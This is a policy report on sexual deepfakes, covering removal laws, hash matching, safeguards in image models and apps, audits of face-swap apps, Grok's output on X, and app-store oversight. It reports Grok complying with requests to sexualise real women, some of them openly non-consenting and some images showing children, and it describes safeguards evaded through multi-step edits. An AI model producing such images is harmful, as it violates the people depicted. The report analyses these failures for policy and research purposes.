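StopNCII, a free service for adults, can stop some copies before anyone sees them. The person in the picture selects it on her own device, which computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, and sends only the hash. Participating companies can then compare the hash with pictures on their services and remove matches. Harlan and colleagues list Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit and X as partners. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service for images of people under 18, confusingly called Take It Down.

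An ordinary file hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it catches only exact copies. Matching services for pictures generally use perceptual hashes, which record the broad pattern of light and dark. PDQ, a method published by Meta, shrinks a picture, discards its colour and turns the result into 256 ones and zeros. Software then counts the positions where two pictures' hashes differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 positions, as expected by chance, and Meta suggests treating 31 or fewer as a match. A copy saved at lower quality might differ in ten positions and be caught, but heavier editing can push the difference above 31, and the software then misses the copy.

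Each new fake made from the same photograph needs its own hash, which is a serious limit because nudify apps work so fast. Hash matching also fails on sites that don't take part and in encrypted chats that companies can't scan. A woman needs a copy of the fake to register it, so she can't do this if she has only heard about it from a friend.

### What survivors and researchers found

Li and colleagues conducted their interviews between April and August 2025, a year before the duty took effect. The most common complaint was that platforms did not reply, or replied too late to help. One woman said her photo stayed on Tumblr for two weeks while people copied it to other sites. She thought a reported picture "should be taken down immediately while they review it". It took another woman lawsuits and almost seven weeks to learn from Instagram who was sending her pictures to people she knew.

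Three of the 13 could stop reporting within about half a day, and all three were minors when it happened. Most of the others needed months or years, and two were still reporting at the time of the study. The study included only people who had at least started to report, so it leaves out those who gave up before starting. The interviews show the stages at which people get stuck, but 13 interviews can't establish how often platforms fail.

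Indicator checked its 16 services three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline it had found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all but Apple's App Store. For five services it found no link that worked without an account, which matters to depicted people who have never used the service. Two of the five promised such a link from 19 May. The review did not establish whether the services removed the images people reported.

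Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on seven large platforms between February and May 2026 and found that most left reported pictures visible during review. Nobody appears to have repeated the X test since the duty began, and the Act doesn't require platforms to publish the share of valid requests they meet within 48 hours, so that share is unknown.

### What the FTC has done

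FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to more than a dozen companies in May 2026 to remind them of the deadline. The recipients included Amazon, Apple, Discord, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, according to Fox LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026). When enforcement began on 19 May, the agency opened its complaint site and warned of penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). If each ignored request counts as one violation, a platform that ignored 100 could owe about $5.3 million.

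The next day the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools and seemed to have no removal process. The FTC wrote that the letters were not a formal finding that anyone had broken the law. There was no known lawsuit or fine under the removal duty by early December. The agency has mostly worked on publicity since then, including an event for librarians in December.

CyberScoop reported that, before the deadline, experts questioned whether the FTC had the resources and will to enforce the duty. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that she expected platforms close to the Trump administration, especially X, to face few consequences.

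### False requests

The Take It Down Act, like the NO FAKES bill, makes removing a picture safer for a platform than leaving it up. The National Law Review explains that the Act protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith. Pfefferkorn calls the result "shoot first, ask questions never" and worries about malicious requests against trans people, sex workers and political speech. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a helpline for victims, also objects that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints. President Trump told Congress that he would use the law for himself.

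The X test supports this worry. X acted on every copyright notice, even though the notices came from invented women with randomly generated addresses. The legal threat made X act quickly, but X evidently did not check carefully who was asking.

Harlan and colleagues reply that leaving a real victim's picture online does far more harm than temporarily removing a lawful one. They want platforms to remove a picture as soon as the depicted person states that it is nonconsensual, and then to let the uploader appeal. This is a good answer for nude pictures, since most uploaders lose little from having a post down for a few days, while a sexual deepfake can spread too widely to be removed in that time. But it depends on an appeal process, which the Act does not require. A sex worker whose own pictures are removed after a false request may lose income and have no way to get them restored. Congress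 could fix this without lengthening the 48-hour deadline by requiring platforms to hear appeals quickly and by penalising people who knowingly send false requests, as the NO FAKES bill would do for digital replicas.

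## Blocking the image in the model or the app

The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires removal only after somebody reports a picture that is already online. A safeguard in the model or app keeps the picture from being made. It can therefore protect people whom removal laws don't, such as a woman whose classmate would otherwise have made a sexual deepfake of her and kept it on his phone. But this protection depends on companies installing safeguards. In a 2026 test of 155 face-swap apps, only 30 blocked every nude picture the researchers tried.

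### Where a company can stop an image

A model maker decides which pictures to train the model on. The company that runs the model can check each written request, each uploaded photograph, and each finished picture before the user receives it.

A model maker can filter the training data by running a nudity detector over the pictures and discarding those it flags, so that the finished model draws naked bodies badly or not at all. Detectors also flag harmless pictures. Stability AI filtered heavily for version 2 of its Stable Diffusion model in November 2022 and relaxed the filter two weeks later because it had removed too many ordinary pictures of people. Filtering doesn't stop face-swap apps, because the user supplies the nude body and the software adds only a face. It doesn't stop bikini pictures either, unless the model maker discards beach photographs too.

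A company can also refuse certain requests about real people. The strictest rule is to refuse to alter any photograph of a person. This would end nearly all sexual deepfakes on the service, but also avatar portraits, restored family photographs and political satire. The big general-purpose image editors allow edits of real people and try to refuse the sexual ones.

*Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a January post in which Elon Musk wrote that Grok, with its adult setting on, should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. This rule is harder to apply than a ban on all nudity because the software has to determine whether a face belongs to a real person. It may recognise a film star, but nothing in a private woman's photograph distinguishes it from a realistic picture of someone who doesn't exist.

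Checking uploaded pictures for nudity suits face-swap apps, because an abusive user has to upload a picture of a nude body. It does not help with nudify apps, where the uploaded picture shows a clothed woman. Checking the generated picture covers both cases, however the user phrased the request.

Either check depends on a detector that scores each picture, and the company blocks pictures that score above a threshold it chooses. Suppose that 300 of every 10,000 pictures are sexual deepfakes, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other pictures. It blocks 285 sexual deepfakes and misses 15, but it also blocks 194 harmless pictures, so about two in five of the blocked pictures are mistakes. Lowering the threshold catches more of the deepfakes but also blocks more harmless pictures, which annoys more paying customers.

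A nudity detector is little help when an app puts a woman in a bikini, because the result could pass for a real holiday photograph. The company has to compare the original picture with the generated one to see whether the person is wearing less. Minnesota's suspended ban depends on the same comparison. The comparison wrongly blocks a shopper who wants to see herself in a swimsuit. To serve her, the company has to find out whether she is the person in the photograph.

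| Safeguard | What it stops | What it wrongly blocks | Who must install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | A model inventing a nude body | Pictures of people that help the model draw ordinary bodies | The model maker, before training |
| Refusing requests about real people | Sexual edits that the software recognises as such | Satire, portraits and family photographs, if the rule is broad | Whoever runs the model |
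| Checking the upload for nudity | Face swaps onto nude bodies | Art, medical pictures, some swimwear | The app maker |
| Checking the finished picture | Nude pictures, whatever the request | The same, plus nudes that a consenting adult wanted | The app maker or whoever runs the model |
| Verifying consent | Use of a stranger's face | Harmless edits of friends and relatives who aren't there to confirm | The app maker |

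### Verifying consent

A nude picture is a sexual deepfake if the person depicted did not consent to it, and no detector can determine consent from the pixels. Most apps leave the question of consent to their terms of service. Daffalla and colleagues found terms for 106 of the 155 face-swap apps they tested, and 38 of those included a clause instructing users to get consent from the people in their pictures. Apps with such a clause were no more likely to have a working filter than apps without one.

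Companion apps, which let users chat with an invented partner, have the same problem. Indicator reports that researchers at the University of Washington and Georgetown University examined 30 of them. Fourteen let users upload a picture of a real person to shape the companion's appearance, and nine of the 30 could generate explicit images. Grace Brigham, one of the researchers, told Indicator that the apps seem to rely mainly on reports from the people affected. But a woman whose colleague has made a private chatbot of her will probably never find out about it, and so won't report it.

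A real check would ask the user for a live selfie and compare it with the uploaded photograph. This would suit avatar apps, where the user and the depicted person are supposed to be the same. OpenAI's video app Sora, released in September 2025, required people who wanted to let others use their likeness to record themselves first. They could then choose who was allowed to put them in videos.

A selfie check is less useful in a face-swap app, because the person whose body appears in the clip isn't the one holding the phone. It also creates a legal problem, because the app has to scan both faces to compare them, and in Illinois BIPA requires a written release from each person. If a user uploads a photograph of a classmate who hasn't signed a release, the scan that catches the user could be unlawful. An app maker could reduce the risk by deleting the measurements at once, but BIPA has no exception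 for scans that protect the person scanned.

### Why labels and watermarks don't prevent the harm

Some image generators print a visible label on their pictures. Others add an invisible watermark to the pixels, or record in the file's metadata which tool made the picture. These marks are useful against political fakes and fraud, where the damage comes from people believing the picture.

A sexual deepfake does harm even if nobody believes it is real. Labeling it as AI-generated doesn't prevent that harm, because the image has already been made and sent by the time anyone reads the label. A label could even help the person who posted it, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers a digital forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image.

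Hidden marks have a narrower use as evidence. For the woman whose classmate used an unknown app, a watermark could identify the company to sue. But only companies that want their pictures to be traceable add such marks, so nudify apps are the least likely to use them. Many messaging services and websites also strip the hidden note when they re-save a picture.

### Models that people download

A company that runs a model on its own computers can fix a weak filter for every user the same day. It loses that ability if it publishes the model's files, because anyone who downloads them has a complete copy that works offline and sends no data back to the company. If the company later finds that the model makes sexual deepfakes too easily, it can publish a safer version, but the old copies will keep working.

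The checks on uploads and finished pictures are usually separate programs that run alongside the model. Whoever controls the computer, whether a company with a server or a person at home, decides whether they run. Filtering the training data lasts longer because it changes the model, though people can sometimes restore what the filter removed by training a downloaded model further on pictures they choose. According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, earlier research found many models on public sharing sites that people could use to depict someone without consent.

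Once people can download a model, its maker's main remaining control is the licence, which can forbid certain uses. Daffalla and colleagues note that Stability AI updated its policy to ban sexual deepfakes. The ban gives the company grounds to sue a business that breaks it, but has no practical effect on somebody working alone at home. The maker of a downloadable model therefore has to put most safeguards in place before release.

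An app maker who builds a product on a downloaded model still controls that product. Daffalla and colleagues read the privacy policies of the apps they tested. Of the 98 apps that disclosed how they handled face data, 81 sent the pictures to a server and 17 processed them on the phone. The makers of those 81 apps could all add a nudity check on their servers without the original model maker's help.

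### What 155 face-swap apps blocked

Daffalla and colleagues searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps, 210 from each. They excluded 165 that had no feature for combining two still pictures of the user's choice, and another 100 that were no longer in the store, would not run, or were not in English.

The researchers tested each of the remaining 155 apps by hand with four pairs of AI-generated pictures. Each pair was a clothed portrait and a standing nude, and the pairs showed a lighter-skinned woman, a darker-skinned woman, a lighter-skinned man and a darker-skinned man. The researchers checked that the nudes depicted no real person. If an app returned a vague error, they tried again with only clothed pictures. If that worked, they concluded that the app had blocked the nudity, and if it didn't, they dropped the app as broken.

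| Result | iOS | Android | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced all four nude swaps | 68 (80.0%) | 41 (58.6%) | 109 (70.3%) |
| Blocked some of the four | 7 (8.2%) | 9 (12.9%) | 16 (10.3%) |
| Blocked all four | 10 (11.8%) | 20 (28.6%) | 30 (19.4%) |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

Some of the 109 warned users against explicit pictures and then made them anyway. Another blurred the genitals, which the researchers fairly counted as a failure because the picture still showed a mostly nude person.

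The gap between the two stores is statistically significant (p = 0.012). The researchers suggest this is because Google requires AI apps to block prohibited content, while Apple had no equivalent rule. That is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, because different companies may publish in each store.

Half of the 16 inconsistent apps failed only on pictures of darker-skinned people. Five of them let through only the man and three only the woman. Three other apps failed only on lighter-skinned people, and five failed on a mixture. The pattern is not surprising, because earlier research has found that nudity detectors work less well on some skin tones, but this study is weak evidence for it. Eleven tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as eight to three about 23% of the time. Each category also had only one pair of pictures, so the pose or lighting in one nude could explain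 some of the failures.

Reface, the app at the centre of Kyland Young's lawsuit, was the most popular in the sample, with more than 100 million installs on Android alone. Both its versions blocked three of the pairs but failed on the darker-skinned man. The company had evidently installed a filter, which puts it ahead of most competitors, but in an app this widely used, that gap leaves many people unprotected.

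Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones. Paying didn't help either. Of the apps that produced all four swaps, 56% charged for the feature, compared with 30% of those that blocked all four. Neither the store descriptions nor the terms of service predicted the result, so parents and store reviewers can't tell whether a face-swap app has a filter without trying it.

Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that the makers of the underlying models had not designed them to avoid this use, and that neither the app makers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. The app makers have the easiest job of the three because nudity detectors are cheap and widely available, and 30 of these apps had one that worked on all four pairs.

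Four still pictures are enough to show that an app has no filter, but they are a much weaker test of how good a filter is. An app that let through one nude picture in five would still block all four test pairs 41% of the time, so some of the 30 probably let some nude pictures through. The researchers also did not try to get around the filters, as a determined user might. They left out apps that swap faces only in video (21) or on a live camera (10), and they searched for only one phrase. Some apps may also treat AI-generated pictures differently from photographs. Most of these limitations make it likely that the true number of unsafe face-swap apps is higher than 109.

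The test did not cover 50 apps because their users could choose only from the app maker's own pictures. None of those pictures was nude, though 22 of the apps offered sexually suggestive ones. A fixed library is a fairly strong safeguard for the person whose face a user uploads, since the app maker decides which bodies are available. It does not protect the performers in the library, who have the same complaint as Young.

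### Grok on X

xAI put a general image editor inside a social network before the safeguards were ready. In December 2025 it added a feature that let any user tag Grok under someone else's post and ask it to alter the picture, according to a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against the company. Grok then posted the result publicly.

Interest in Grok's image generation rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days from that date, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

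The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, reached a higher figure. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to roughly 23,000, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

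The Center's count of 3 million covers any image of a person in underwear, swimwear or a sexual pose, so not all of them are sexual deepfakes. The Center did not assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out. Some were users' pictures of themselves, and Musk's bikini picture would have counted. Even if only one in ten of the images showed somebody who had not agreed, Grok would have published 300,000 nonconsensual pictures in eleven days, compared with the 43,000 videos MrDeepfakes hosted at its peak.

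xAI and X tightened the rules in stages. On 8 January they limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying users, which cut the number of images sharply but did not change what a paying user could ask for. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too. It also said it would block all users from generating real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as the German broadcaster DW reported. Whether a woman was protected from that second kind of picture therefore depended on the user's location and not on hers.

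Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. By mid-March xAI required a subscription for image generation there as well.

A subscription has some value as a safeguard because payment ties an account to a real person whom police or a plaintiff can find. But the company also earns money from the users it has failed to stop.

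### What a 3% rate means

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* has the best measurement of Grok after these changes. X refused the researchers' request for data under the EU's Digital Services Act. They then collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 by repeatedly sampling the newest replies from Grok's account. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041.

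An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for and received a sexual deepfake. One person reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the full sample. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding them leaves 1,469, or 2.94%. The total is unlikely to be far too low, because the model rarely missed a case in an earlier test on 200 conversations. However, the count depends on one reviewer's judgment, and the three reviewers in that test sometimes disagreed about what counted as intimate.

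For every 10,000 conversations in which Grok made an image, the results work out as follows:

| Per 10,000 image conversations | Number |
|---|---|
| Ended in a sexualised picture of a real person | 305 |
| Of these, the user wrote about someone else | 294 |
| People shown in the 305 | about 364 |
| Of these, people who looked feminine | about 295 |
| Of these, people the AI model classed as private individuals | about 83 |

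In the nine days before the surge, Grok posted about 34,600 images a day. At that pace, and assuming one image per conversation, even a rate of 300 in 10,000 (3%) would mean more than 1,000 sexual deepfakes a day on one website.

The rate covers only conversations that produced an image, so it leaves out every request that Grok refused and can't show how well the safeguards work. If users send 10,000 requests, 1,000 of them for sexual deepfakes, and Grok refuses 700 of those, it makes 9,300 images, of which 300, or 3.2%, are abusive. If only 300 of the 10,000 requests are abusive and Grok grants them all, the rate is almost the same, 3%, even though there is no safeguard at all. The study also can't show whether the January changes helped, because it has no data from before them. The Center's 65% can't serve as the earlier figure, because it is based on a much wider definition and was measured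 during a craze.

The 3% is also not a reliable estimate for private use. Public requests on X carry the user's account name, which probably puts off some people who would ask in Grok's app, where the January limits did not apply at first. But some users tag Grok under a woman's post because she and her followers will see the result, and they would not have that reason to make the image in private. The private rate could be higher or lower, and only the company has the records to calculate it.

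Content creators made up 25.1% of the people depicted, celebrities 23.9%, private individuals 22.7%, adult performers 6.2% and politicians 5.3%. These shares are rough, because the AI model assigned the right role in only 52% of the cases the researchers checked. They think the share for private individuals is more likely too low than too high. The finding that 80.9% of the people depicted looked feminine is much more reliable. Musk was among the most frequent named targets.

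The study also suggests that Grok's safeguards fail when users combine changes to an image. About three-quarters of the confirmed conversations combined two or more kinds of change, such as clothing and pose. A filter that checks each request separately can allow every step and miss the overall result. The researchers recommend that X check the whole conversation, including the original picture, before Grok posts anything.

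Suspending users who request these images is simpler and might help as much. The 1,526 conversations came from 839 users, and nine of them accounted for 20.3%, or about 34 sexual deepfakes each in five weeks. Those nine and another 161 repeat requesters together accounted for 56.2%. If X had suspended each user after the first confirmed case, it could have prevented up to 45% of the conversations, because 687 were a user's second or later.

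### How other image generators compare

The leading companies have similar written rules, and the differences appear only when somebody tests the products. OpenAI has described checks on the request, the uploaded picture and the finished image in ChatGPT. Daffalla and colleagues report that Google's Gemini has both a policy against sexual content and technical safeguards to enforce it. X's safety team says that Grok also prohibits explicit images of real people made without their consent.

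Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a January 2026 test in which nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised pictures of people, in some cases adding that the person did not consent. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the middle of the month (82%) and 29 of 43 later on (67%), according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI Produces Sexualized Images in Recent Tests Despite New Restrictions*. With so few requests, a fall of that size could easily be due to chance.

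The reporters then gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined, usually with a warning about altering someone's appearance without permission. This is the clearest evidence that xAI's results were avoidable, since competitors with similar abilities refused requests that Grok fulfilled two times out of three.

The reporters' test is weaker evidence that the competitors are safe. A request that announces the person's lack of consent is the easiest kind to refuse, and a boy with a classmate's photograph won't mention consent. ChatGPT and Gemini had also let through the bikini edits that WIRED reported. Llama is a family of downloadable models, so a refusal by the version the reporters used is little evidence of how a copy on somebody's own computer would respond.

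In June, after the test, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit material still on Grok. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November, X's safety team replied that users had deliberately got round the safeguards and that the company had since strengthened them. Some users may have done so, but the Reuters reporters had told Grok openly that the people in the pictures did not consent. Popular AI notes that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state sued.

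ChatGPT and Gemini have no equivalent of the study of 50,041 conversations, because their users' conversations are private. Outsiders can only send their own requests and record the results. This is legally risky, because testers may have to handle or create nude pictures to see whether a filter works. Daffalla and colleagues ask lawmakers to exempt good-faith testing with AI-generated nudes from the laws on sexual deepfakes. Such an exemption would do little harm if it were limited to pictures of people who don't exist, and it would let researchers repeat the face-swap audit on the general editors that far more people use.

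## Keeping abusive apps out of app stores and advertising

Even app makers that install no safeguards usually reach phone customers through Apple's App Store or Google Play. Both companies ban nudify apps, and Google once removed 31 within hours. But researchers still found dozens in the stores each time they looked in 2026, and Apple and Google had sold advertisements for some of them.

### What the rules ban

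| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | No "overtly sexual or pornographic material" | No nudity, and no sexually suggestive poses by people who are nude or "minimally clothed" |
| Undressing | No nonconsensual intimate images (named in the rules since October 2026) | No apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing" |
| Generative AI | Apps must prevent and remove intimate images made with AI (since October 2026) | AI apps must block prohibited content |
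| Age ratings | Based on the app maker's own answers | Also based on the app maker's own answers |
| Advertisements in the store | No "adult-oriented themes or graphic content" | No synthetic content that is sexually explicit or contains nudity |

The version of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* in force in April 2026 banned pornography and services used mainly for the "objectification of real people", such as voting on who is attractive. Neither rule mentioned undressing or AI. Google's rules were more specific, but their ban on undressing apps covered only apps that claimed to undress people. A face-swap app that made no such claim broke Google's rules only if it produced pictures that violated them.

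Apple changed its guidelines in October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit that investigates large technology companies, asked it about a forthcoming report. According to Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a news page for app makers, apps must now "proactively prevent and remove" nonconsensual intimate images. Apple can remove app makers from the store if they lack adequate safeguards or ignore a warning. A second rule bans "bait-and-switch" apps, which show reviewers one thing and customers another.

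Tsai (2026) says in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* that Apple had already banned all this, which is true of pornography and hidden features, but the requirement to have safeguards appears to be new. Most of the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested had no filter, and none advertised undressing people. A reviewer can now reject such an app for lacking a filter, without deciding whether a photo editor is pornographic.

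### From review to search results

Apple reviews every app before publishing it. The app maker has to give reviewers full access, keep its servers running during the review and describe every new feature. Google Play also reviews apps.

Age ratings depend more heavily on the app maker's honesty. In January, researchers found that a video app rated 9 and up in Apple's store and 13 and up in Google's undressed a woman in a test photograph. A face-swap app that also produced nudes was rated for people over 17 in Apple's store and for everyone in Google's. Google says the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings in its store, but these also start from what the app maker reports.

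Since 16 November, Apple has also asked app makers whether their app includes a virtual companion that engages in sexual or romantic content. Apps with such a companion get a minimum rating of 18. Makers of existing apps have until 12 January 2027 to answer. The rule will affect some companion apps but not photo editors, and app makers can answer falsely.

Both stores also influence which apps people find by ranking search results, suggesting search terms as people type, and selling advertisements that appear among the results. In April, searches for "nudify" and "undress" still led to nudify apps, but by October both stores had blocked those terms.

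### Three tests in 2026

The Tech Transparency Project tested Apple's and Google's app stores three times, using AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. The testers asked each editing or video app to undress a clothed woman, and each face-swap app to put her face on a nude body. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* and *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* describe the first two tests.

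| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the testers found apps | Searches such as "nudify", plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | Top 10 results for each of 7 search terms | Top 15 results for each of 14 search terms |
| Apps that could undress someone | 55 on Google Play, 47 on the App Store | 20 of 49 on Google Play, 18 of 46 on the App Store | 135 across both stores |
| Downloads of those apps | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
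| Revenue of those apps | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
| Removed afterwards | Google 31, Apple 28 | Google 7, Apple 15 | Google suspended apps but gave no number |

In January, 38 of the apps were in both stores, so the testers had found 64 different apps. The group later said it had found "more than 100," which counts those 38 twice. Its definition is also broad, since an app qualified if it could put a woman in a bikini. The group used only free features in the first two tests, and it counted some paid apps because their home screens displayed templates for undressing people.

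In the April test of how people reach these apps, the testers used new accounts with no history and recorded every search suggestion. Apple's suggestions led them to nine nudify apps and Google's to two. In three of the seven Apple searches, the top result was an ad for a nudify app, and Apple itself sells and places the ads in its store. In two searches, Google showed a row of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. About 40% of the results in each store could undress someone, but that rate applies to searches using words like "undress", not to photo apps in general.

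For the October test, Tech Transparency Project set up four accounts for a 13-year-old boy, two with each company, and turned on parental controls for one account at each. Every account could download dozens of nudify apps, and both companies showed the accounts ads for more. The controls limited the boy to apps rated suitable for a 13-year-old and required a parent to approve each download. They didn't block these nudify apps because the apps had that rating. A real parent would still have had to approve each one, but would have seen it labeled suitable. Neither company suggested parental controls when the testers entered the boy's age.

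### What the October totals include

The 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue are worldwide totals for the 135 apps, whatever people used them for. The October search terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which bring up general-purpose tools. The average app in the October test had earned about $29 million, compared with less than $2 million in January, and a few very large editing apps probably explain most of the difference. The totals don't show how many people made a sexual deepfake, or how many of them were children.

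The money also went mostly to the app makers. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) treats the $3.9 billion as Apple's and Google's own revenue. But the stores take up to 30% of purchases inside apps, so if customers paid $3.9 billion in total, the two companies received at most about $1.2 billion, including their share of harmless subscriptions.

### Apps that change after review

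In November 2026, WIRED used research by the nonprofit AI Forensics to report on a network of more than 400 linked apps and web domains that hid tools for making sexual deepfakes. The apps posed as everyday services such as language lessons and workout coaching, according to Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026). In September, 27 of the apps were live on Google Play, with more than 350,000 downloads in total, and many were rated for all ages.

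The apps took their content from websites that the operator controlled. A server determined whether each person saw the harmless version or the sexual one, and reviewers saw the harmless one. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that Apple told WIRED the apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers had replaced the website's content afterwards.

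Before publishing an app, stores review its files and whatever its website shows at the time. If the operator later changes only the website, the app on the phone stays the same, so there is no new version to review. Apple's new rule makes this deception easier to punish but does not help detect it, and Tsai is right that this kind of review can only catch it after the fact. To find it sooner, the stores would have to retest live apps regularly, on phones that the operator cannot identify as the stores' own.

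The operator's advertising would have been another clue. Researchers discovered the network by following links from explicit advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The news site Context had found the same mismatch in four apps that looked like harmless photo editors in Apple's store, while their makers promoted them on Meta's platforms for removing women's clothes. Developers who hide an app's purpose from reviewers still have to reveal it to customers, so comparing store listings with advertisements elsewhere would be an easy check.

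### Whether removed apps come back

Apple removed 19 of the network's apps after WIRED contacted it, and Google had already removed most of the network's apps from its own store. Apple says that last year it blocked more than 150,000 apps with safety problems and closed 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Those totals cover every kind of violation, so they can't show what share of nudify apps Apple catches.

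Some app makers respond to pressure. The Tech Transparency Project retested three apps that had produced nudes for its January report, and all three refused to do so again. They still put the woman in the test photo in a bikini, which the group considers a breach of Google's rules.

Operators who set out to deceive the stores replace removed apps with new ones. At one point the network was registering about 30 new app websites a week, and similar apps were still appearing as WIRED finished its report. Nobody appears to have tracked how often a removed app or its maker returns. The rise from 64 apps in January to 135 in October does not show this either, because the October search was much wider.

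Removing an app from a store also doesn't disable copies already installed. In the October test, apps that Apple and Google had removed from their stores kept working on the test phones. A student who installed a nudify app before its removal can keep using it until the maker's server shuts down.

### Advertisers and payments

Meta says that in 2025 it barred the Hong Kong company that appears to run the network from buying advertisements, because the company had not obeyed a cease-and-desist letter. AI Forensics still found tens of thousands of explicit deepfake advertisements linked to the network in 2026, which gave false names for whoever had paid. After WIRED gave Meta the list of domains, Meta took action against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising.

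Banning a company by name does little if it can open another account under a different name. Meta's lawsuit against the maker of CrushAI has the same weakness, since it names one company. Checking the identity of whoever pays for the ads would make replacement accounts harder to open and leave a record that police or a plaintiff could use. Meta's own business partners may be part of the problem. In July 2026 the Tech Transparency Project linked one of Meta's main advertising partners in China to thousands of advertisements for nudify apps.

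Google has known about the problem in its own advertising for at least two years. 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows* cites the outlet's 2024 finding that Google showed promoted results to people who searched for undressing apps, although Google's advertising rules banned them.

Payments are a more promising place to intervene, because Apple and Google themselves process purchases made inside these apps. The Tech Transparency Project asked both companies what they do with the revenue from nudify apps that break their rules, and neither answered. Refunding customers or giving the commission to services for victims would at least stop the companies from profiting. Nudify websites depend on other payment companies. Sherman notes that 47 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to technology and financial companies in August 2025, asking them to act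 against nonconsensual sexual images.

### San Francisco's letters

David Chiu, the San Francisco city attorney who had sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google on 16 July 2026. The letters listed eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's, most of them presented as face-swap apps. According to TechSpot, Chiu demanded that the companies remove the apps, stop processing payments for their developers, and conduct repeated reviews to keep replacements out. The companies had 28 days to explain how they would comply.

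Google removed all five. Apple removed three, began closing their developers' accounts and told four other developers to fix violations, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps from the App*. Apple's statement didn't account for the eighth app. The city was not known to have sued either company by early December.

The letters accuse the companies of helping to sell illegal deepfake pornography by hosting the apps, processing the payments and taking a share. They rely on California's deepfake statute, which the state recently extended to cover those who knowingly or recklessly help. After receiving the letters, neither company could easily claim ignorance of those 13 apps. Each violation could bring a penalty of $25,000, which TechSpot describes as the minimum and Malwarebytes as the maximum.

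Section 230 is the stores' main defence. According to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026), courts have often treated app stores as distributors of other companies' material, and the city hopes to avoid that protection by focusing on payments. A federal judge in California accepted a similar distinction in 2022, when players of casino-style apps sued Apple, Google and Facebook. He held that Section 230 protected the companies for hosting and promoting the apps but not for processing the payments. However, in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill*, the Ninth Circuit allowed a payment company, among other defendants, to use Section 230. The city's theory is plausible but untested for sexual deepfakes.

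### Whether stores should be liable

In May 2026 a coalition of 55 civil-society groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google (EPIC, 2026). The practical case for holding the two app stores liable is strong. An app's maker may be anonymous, abroad or out of business by the time a depicted person learns the app's name, while the stores are easy to find and can stop an app from gaining new customers within a day. They also earn money from the app while it is listed.

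Liability might also make enforcement more even. In January 2026 three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores because of the sexualised pictures Grok was making. Both apps stayed, while dozens of smaller ones disappeared within days of the Tech Transparency Project's first report. Apple's rule against objectifying real people applies to services used "primarily" for that purpose, so it does not cover an app with enough other uses.

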